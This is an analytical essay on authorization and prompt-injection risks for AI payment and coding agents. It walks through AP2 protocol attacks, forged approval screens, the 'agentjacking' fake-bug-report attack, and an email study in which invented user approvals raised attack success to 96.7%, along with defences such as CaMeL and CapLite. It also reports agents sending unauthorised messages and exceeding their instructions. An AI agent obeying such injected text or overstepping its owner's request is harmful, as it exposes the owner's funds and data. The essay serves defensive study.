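The results were all or nothing because the checks are fixed rules, and a verifier that doesn't check for repeated nonces can't detect them. The simulation is more informative about overhead and concurrency. With both checks, the verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. Storing nonces that expired after five minutes would take about 12 megabytes in the ten-second test, and more in a longer run at that rate. The simulation used a mock shop, and a real payment company with data centres on two continents would find it harder to keep a single record of used nonces.

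Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats that AP2 still faced and rated eight of them high. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so their results show how an AP2 system can fail, but not how many real ones would.

In one demonstration, an attacker removed the replay defences by getting the agent to use an old version of the protocol. When the agent searched for a shop, the attacker replied with a protocol address in which the digit "1" replaced the letter "l". The agent compared addresses loosely, so it accepted this one and connected to a server that supported only the old version. All later signatures were valid under the old rules. An agent that requires an exact match, and stops when it doesn't get one, isn't vulnerable to this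 attack.

Another attack exploited a credential provider that served many shops and stored payment tokens by transaction, without recording which shop each token belonged to. A small merchant submitted transaction references it had collected and received the token of a rival's customer. As with HashiCorp's Terraform server, the fix is to check that a stored credential belongs to the caller.

A fraudster with a stolen card number could also skip the fresh check. AP2 mandates can include a `risk_data` field, which is supposed to hold signals that the trusted surface collects. In Google's sample code, the shopping agent fills in this field and nobody verifies where the data came from. The fraudster ran his own agent and wrote in the field that the cardholder had already completed an extra check, so the payment processor didn't ask for the one-time code. Aviv and colleagues advise verifiers to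 reject risk data that an authorised source hasn't signed.

### Genuine approvals of the wrong thing

Transaction binding guarantees that the bank carries out what the owner signed, but she may have misunderstood what she was signing. The agent chooses the offers she sees and drafts the mandate, and anyone who influences the agent can influence both. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier study of AP2, used prompt injection to attack a shopping agent. According to Aviv and colleagues' summary, malicious content changed the agent's product rankings and leaked user data even though the mandates were signed.

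In Aviv and colleagues' example, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. A sub-agent is supposed to compare the draft mandate with this request, but a careless update to its prompt lets it accept differences that seem justified. A dishonest shop claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The trusted surface displays both terms, describing them as room for checkout costs. The user approves the mandate, and the shop charges $80 for the camera.

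Nobody forged a signature or hid a field in this case. The example depends on several failures at once, and Aviv and colleagues didn't measure how many shoppers would accept the explanation. They propose that ordinary code in the trusted surface display the exact maximum, say plainly when any payee is allowed, and reject a mandate above the user's limit. The limit has to come directly from the user, because an agent passing it on could report $80 instead.

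The text on the screen can also differ from the signed data. In a sample AP2 request, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen in one object and the mandates in another. The screen text gives the price as "USD 150.00", and the mandate gives it as 15000 cents. These amounts match, but a trusted surface that displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates would let the agent show one price and obtain a signature for another. A mismatch could also happen by accident, because AP2 defines the limits of an amount range in whole cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. The safest design generates the screen text from the exact data to be signed.

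#### Forged approval dialogs

Coding agents usually ask for approval in the same window where they work, and the model may write part of the request. In 2025 the security company Checkmarx demonstrated attacks in which outside text influenced these requests, so that a developer saw a harmless description and approved a command that did something else. The software correctly recorded that a person had approved the command.

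Aviv and colleagues list two related threats to payments. A tool can display a fake payment confirmation through the Model Context Protocol's feature for asking questions, which leaves no record in the trusted surface. An attacker can also take over the consent screen and display a decoy while the real mandate is signed underneath. Neither is among the eight threats they rated high.

To prevent such forgeries, fixed code should write the question from the actual tool call and show the whole call. Any explanation from the agent should appear in a separate area, marked as the agent's, where it can't push the command out of view. A confirmation on the owner's phone is harder to imitate than one in the chat because the agent doesn't draw that screen. The display also has to include something the owner can judge. She probably doesn't know the timber supplier's account number, but she would notice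 "account number changed yesterday".

### Approval fatigue

A person who receives many requests may stop reading them. South's OpenID paper predicts that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread and warns of "reflexive approval", but includes no measurements. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests.

The 93% acceptance rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 7% of requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would accept 93% of requests and stop every harmful one. Someone who refused 7% at random would also accept 93%, but would let through about 93% of the harmful requests. To distinguish between these reviewers, researchers would have to plant requests that users should refuse and count how many they accept. The acceptance rate does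 show that most prompts interrupt people for actions they then allow.

One remedy is to ask the user less often. Anthropic said in 2025 that isolating Claude Code from most files and network addresses had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The agent can run commands freely within the isolated area and needs the user's approval only to reach something outside it. This suits programming better than payments, because a payment has to reach a system outside the isolated area.

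The bank can ask for approval only when a payment is high-risk. It might let the joinery firm's agent pay $1,840 to a supplier it has paid twenty times, but require approval to send the same amount to a new account. Amount alone is a poor criterion, because a thief can split a large payment into smaller ones. A limit of $5,000 a day would stop the thief after two payments of $2,500, if the bank counts payments from all the firm's agents together. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved gaps in agent authorization.

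Prompting the owner less often also means she must grant broader permission in advance, which South's paper recognises as a conflict with giving an agent only the access it needs. This trade-off is easier to judge for a spending limit than for most permissions, because the owner can decide how much money she could afford to lose in a day but has no comparable number for access to her mail.

### Whether the approver has the authority

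In a larger organisation, the system has to check that the person who approved a payment was entitled to do so, because a finance director's passkey still works after the board has lowered her approval limit. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol for checking this at the moment of payment. They work for ChainIT, which developed the protocol, and they illustrate it with a scenario but do not test it.

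The protocol relies on a versioned record of who may act for the organisation, for what purpose, up to what limit, during what period and with how many approvals. An agent has no authority of its own. Someone listed in the record can grant it a narrower authority, and the system compares each payment with the current record, so the agent's authority can end when its sponsor's does. A proposed payment then goes through five steps:

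1. The software puts the payment's details, including payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, fees and nonce, into a fixed format and computes a hash.
2. A rules engine compares the payment with the authority record and other evidence, such as a sanctions check, and returns a true or false answer with a reason for each rule. The organisation's own settings determine whether the result is to allow, refuse or hold the payment or to ask a person.
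3. If the payment exceeds what the agent may do alone, for instance because the payee is new, a person with independent authority approves that exact hash with a biometric check.
4. The system reserves the amount against the budget.
5. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and the payment system uses it up when it sends the money.

The reservation in step 4 deals with simultaneous requests. Without it, two agents that each try to spend $6,000 from a $10,000 budget could both read the same balance and pass the balance check. With a reservation, the second agent finds only $4,000 left. The session credential that lets an agent prepare payments cannot authorise one, so a thief who copies it still has to pass every later step.

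Two-person approval uses the same hash. The joinery firm could require both the owner and the bookkeeper to approve payments over $5,000. If both sign the hash, any change to the payment after the owner signs invalidates that signature, and the owner has to look again. If they instead approve a description such as "the machine invoice", somebody could change the account number between the two approvals. Blackburn and colleagues point out that this problem is older than agents, since two people can approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to the bank.

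The system also has to verify that the approvals come from two different people, both authorized to give them, and not from two accounts on one phone. The agent that proposed the payment should not count as an approver. If each person would miss a fraudulent payment 20% of the time, two who check independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both rely on the same summary from a misled agent, they will make the same errors, and the chance that both miss the fraud could stay close to 20%. The bookkeeper adds more protection by calling the machine supplier on a number from last year's contract than by rereading the owner's screen.

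Like the runtime's list of public keys, the authority record needs protection from intruders who try to add themselves to it. Changing the record should require confirmation at least as strong as that required for the largest payment it allows.

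## Why a verified identity does not make an action safe

An agent with a valid certificate, a key-bound token and a genuine order from its owner can still do something its owner never wanted. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language, and the engineers had given it permission to write to files in its own directory so it could save them there.

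The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for his debugging output. He did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that each fails. The compiler couldn't refuse all output to its own directory, because some people had a legitimate reason to put it there. Protecting only the billing file wouldn't work either, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone other than its author gave the compiler a new permission.

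The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the engineers who installed it, and could not indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, some of which did not concern files.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The engineers would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for his debugging file. He couldn't supply one for the billing file because he didn't have one.

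### From the compiler to the agent

The joinery firm's payment agent also draws on several sources. The owner's order gives it authority to pay one invoice, and its bank token allows payments of up to $10,000 to anyone. The timber supplier's invoice gives it no authority, but the model reads the order and the invoice as one sequence of text. The runtime attaches the bank token to any payment call the model produces, whichever text led to it.

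Tymshare's customer could enter only a file name, but whoever writes an invoice can include any text, and that text can influence which tool the agent uses and how it uses it. Capabilities therefore help an agent only if it has few of them at a time. If the owner's order gives the agent a capability that permits one payment to the timber supplier, and the runtime offers no other way to pay, hidden text can't redirect the money. If the agent holds a capability for each of the firm's dozen suppliers, hidden text in its mail can still lead it to pick the wrong one.

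Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping a delegation record of who passed authority to whom and a content record of where each piece of content came from, and consulting both at every tool call. A mailbox belongs in both records, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. The delegation record would show that the agent may pay invoices, while the content record would show that the request to pay a particular account came from a stranger's email.

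### Agentjacking

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security demonstrated such an attack using only genuine connections. The company named it "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software, including web pages running in visitors' browsers. A website's code contains a public key that lets any browser submit a report, so anyone can use the key to submit a false one.

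Tenet's researchers submitted false error reports containing an invented "resolution", formatted like Sentry's own advice, with an instruction to run a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the reports through its usual Model Context Protocol connection and ran the command with the developer's privileges. A real attacker could have used this method to collect cloud keys and credentials for private code.

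Every identity check in this chain returns the correct result. The agent belongs to the developer, the developer asked it to fix the errors, the server is Sentry's, and the developer may run commands on that computer. Despite its name, the attack is a prompt injection rather than a session hijack, because cancelling a token would not have stopped it.

Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the command even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Muncaster says the tests covered more than 100 "real-world targets", while Tenet's own post refers to more than 100 agents in controlled testing. Neither gives separate results for each agent, so the 85% is better evidence that the attack works on several products than of the risk in any one of them.

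Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had a public key that accepted false reports. The count doesn't show how many of them had connected a coding agent to Sentry. Tenet sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. Sentry is partly right, because it can't ask every visitor to a website to log in before their browser reports an error. But it could mark which parts of a report came from an unknown sender. Developers can also run the agent in an isolated environment without their credentials, which limits what a planted command can steal. The same weakness affects support tickets and public bug reports,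 which exist to let strangers write to a company.

### Judging a request by its context

An agent can't ignore what outsiders write. Suppose someone emails to ask for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The agent should take the approval into account if it is real, but an attacker could send an email with the same wording when no approval has been given.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that the usual description of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, misses such cases. The paper applies the five parameters of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. In this theory, passing on information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects her doctor to send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to her employer.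 The table applies the five parameters to a request to send the joinery firm's unpaid invoices to its accountant.

| Parameter | Genuine request | What an attacker might fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, who made the request | The owner | A message quoted as the owner's |
| Receiver, who gets the result | The firm's accountant | An address that resembles the accountant's |
| Subject, whose information or interests are involved | The firm and its suppliers | A claim that only the accountant's own files are involved |
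| Information type, what data or action the request involves | A list of unpaid invoices | A "list" that also includes bank details |
| Transmission principle, the authority for the request | The owner's instruction to help with the accounts | An approval that nobody gave |

An attacker succeeds by supplying a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Authentication can establish who the sender is and help establish the receiver, but it leaves most of the other values unverified. Even an agent that gets all five values right must still judge whether the action is legitimate, such as whether it serves the owner's interests.

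#### One clause in an email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails to test how well current defences handle context. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one pair, an email about a contract claimed that company rules had "pre-authorized" the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. The other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contained stock prompt-injection phrases, such as "ignore all instructions".

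Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, each scored all 8,400 emails. Their AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, where AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing produces 0.5. The detectors had little chance of doing better, because they received only the email and not what the user had asked the assistant to do. The result is a good reason not to rely on a detector that reads only the message, but it doesn't show that these detectors miss the cruder attacks Meta built them to catch.

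The emails then went to two models with a tool for sending mail, Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, neither model should have sent anything.

| Model | Sent mail after a neutral email | Sent mail after a false claim of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% |

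The false claim raised these rates by only three or four percentage points. Both models failed mostly because they overlooked the limits of the user's request, whether or not the false claim was present. SecAlign did much worse than the model it was based on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to suppress familiar attack patterns rather than to consider who had authorised what.

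#### Raising the success rate from under 1% to 96.7%

The prepared emails succeeded only 0.67% of the time against a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised sending. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the model write the attacks. It could revise each email up to 15 times in three separate series, with feedback on which part of the context the assistant had accepted. These attacks succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, and the first email of a series was enough in 61.4% of cases.

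The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one scenario, a user named Michelle had asked only for a summary of messages about staff training. The assistant recognised the first attack email as a prompt injection. When a revised email included a made-up reply from Michelle giving permission, the assistant treated that permission as something she had "explicitly stated". Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in role confusion, where a model relies more on the style of a text than on the tag that shows its source.

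The best emails also worked on models they had not been written for: 92.6% of them succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. Emails meant to use only persuasion, with no invented approvals, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, although the attacking model sometimes invented an approval anyway.

The test put the assistant in a harder position than a well-designed product would. The attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions and needed only one success in up to 45 attempts. Those instructions also told the assistant to send mail directly when it seemed appropriate, without asking the user first. A sensible assistant would ask the user about an approval it can't confirm, so the 96.7% figure is for an agent that has to decide alone.

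### Would signed approvals answer the impossibility argument?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize from these results, arguing that an attacker can claim any fact that would make an action appropriate. No fixed rule can prevent every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an agent that believes such claims will carry out some attacks and one that rejects them will refuse some legitimate requests.

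An appendix gives a formal version. Imagine two situations that look exactly alike to the agent after all its checks. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same evidence and the action is wrong. The agent can't treat them differently, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both:

Pr[carries out the attack] + Pr[blocks the appropriate action] = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

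At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. By the same reasoning, no model could reliably pass SudoBench without information about who was asking.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the paper's title overstates the theorem. The theorem applies only where two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can distinguish the situations with a trusted check, the theorem does not apply to them.

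Signed approvals are such a check. Suppose an email to the joinery firm's agent quotes the owner as writing, "My agent can settle these without me." If the runtime accepts permission to pay only from an order signed on her phone, the quotation has no effect. The runtime can tell a genuine approval from a forged one by verifying the signature. Invented messages from the user were the most common trick behind the 96.7%, so this rule should defeat many of those attacks, although the study didn't test it.

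If the owner really did write that sentence to the supplier, the rule makes the agent refuse a payment she wanted. But the agent can then send a request to her phone, and she can sign it within a minute. The mistake only delays the payment, which is much better than having to choose between obeying an attacker and blocking the owner for good, as in the theorem.

Signatures are far less useful for checking claims about the world. If a signed email says that an important client has been waiting since Monday and that the firm could lose the account, the signature proves only who made the claim. A timber supplier can sign an invoice for planks it never delivered. The firm needs a delivery note or a phone call to check the delivery, and an attacker can look for claims that the firm has no way to check.

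For the claims that remain, the firm can choose *p* according to how much harm a mistake would do. A wrongly confirmed meeting is a nuisance, so the agent may as well confirm meetings without proof, but it should stop and ask the owner before making a $6,000 payment. The impossibility argument is therefore strongest for an agent that handles many unfamiliar requests with nobody to consult, and weak for a payment that the owner can approve in person.

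### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Even with a signed order, the agent still has to read the invoice. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, limits what the invoice can affect. Its name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and it builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

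1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a detail from an untrusted document, a quarantined model reads the document and returns the detail as a value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
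5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

For the order "Pay invoice 118 if the total matches our order", the program might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice(118)
total   = extract("total due", invoice)
account = extract("account number", invoice)
if total == our_order_total(118):
    pay(account, total)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to make a second payment of $5,000. The privileged model wrote the program without seeing the invoice, and the program contains only one payment. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can return only a total and an account number.

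Separating the two models does not stop the one that reads the invoice from returning a thief's account number. The tags guard against this by recording that the value `account` came from the invoice. If the firm's policy requires every payee to come from its own supplier list, the interpreter refuses the payment. A better program would look up the account in that list from the start.

The reader tags protect against leaks. If only the owner and the bookkeeper may read the firm's price agreements, a policy can stop the agent from mailing them to a supplier, even when the program legitimately emails that supplier. Hardy's compiler failed because it couldn't keep its authorities apart, whereas CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with the information needed to do so.

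CaMeL examines each tool call only when the program reaches it. If a long job ends with a forbidden payment, CaMeL refuses the payment only after the agent has done all the other work. Its policies also can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as "every incident must be closed before the agent finishes". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the program into a map of its possible steps and looks for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the model receives a description of that path and can rewrite the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

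#### Security and cost

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, measured the drawbacks of CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters). Using AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, they compared several defences, including their own system, CapLite, and Progent, for which the agent's model writes its own access rules.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Average tokens per attempt |
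|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and 17 of the 20 that succeeded involved a single small model. But agents completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it, and used more than three times as many tokens. Many small models failed to write a program that the interpreter would run, one of them in 68% of attempts.

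These drawbacks should be smaller for stronger models. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of attempts that produced no working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. For a payment agent, a mistake in a CaMeL program is also usually safer than a mistake in Progent's access rules, because it tends to make the task fail, whereas a mistake in the rules can let an attack through.

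In CapLite, the model lists the actions it will take before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code, rather than a program written by the model, then requires that every recipient, amount and account number appear in the user's request. The order "Pay invoice 118" states no amount, so CapLite would ask the owner to confirm the amount. Nobody was there to answer such questions in the test, and they accounted for 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures. CapLite doesn't control the text of a message, so an attacker could still influence what the agent writes to a permitted recipient.

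#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and got an attack past all three. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

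The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted, and their programs didn't change. The coordinating agent then included the summary in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction as part of the request and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

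The joinery firm would have the same problem if its payment agent pasted the text of an invoice into its instructions to the invoice agent. A delegation token would correctly identify the agent that passed on the job, but it would not show that some of the instructions came from an invoice.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions, and the data keeps its tags. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% is not very reassuring, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as in the three-agent example. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models. The tests used CaMeL without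 any policies on tool calls, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' plans.

### People with valid access

How well CaMeL's tags work depends on which sources the firm decides to trust. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections by nine properties, including whether the system trusts the source. It gives the example of a malicious instruction in an email. A defence based on sources can restrict the instruction if it comes from outside the organisation, but lets it through if an employee sends the same words and the system trusts internal mail.

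An outsider can also gain this advantage by getting text into a place the agent trusts. Chang and colleagues describe attacks that plant a rule in an agent's long-term memory. In a later session, the agent treats the rule as its own guidance, even though it came from an outsider's document. The memory therefore has to store the source of each entry along with its text.

Trust in a person should depend on the subject. The joinery firm may rely on the bookkeeper for a supplier's phone number without letting her memo add a new payee. Agents struggle with such limits even when nobody means any harm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian set up 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for two things: an internal task that the agent's user had authorised and a message to an outside contact that she had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When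 the user added that outside messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. It is therefore worth including such an instruction, though a rule in the runtime would be more reliable.

In another test, a user let a colleague give the agent a certain kind of task, and the colleague then asked for something else. Three models complied in 30% to 36% of cases when this was the colleague's first request. After a series of ordinary requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier requests seem to have helped the models identify what the permission covered. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that a patient insider could also use early requests to shift what the agent treats as normal.

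An insider with harmful aims may not need to exceed her permissions, as with the bookkeeper's false invoice for $1,900. The hardest case is an owner who tells the agent to bill customers for work the firm never did. Her signature is genuine, she has full authority over the firm's invoices, and CaMeL will treat her request as trusted. The model may refuse if it recognises the fraud. Otherwise, the customers, the bank or an auditor will have to notice it. Her signed order will at least make it hard for her to blame the agent afterwards.

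An identity check also won't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent told to pay this month's timber invoice might come across next month's and pay that too. The firm therefore has to rely on limits on what the agent's tools can do.
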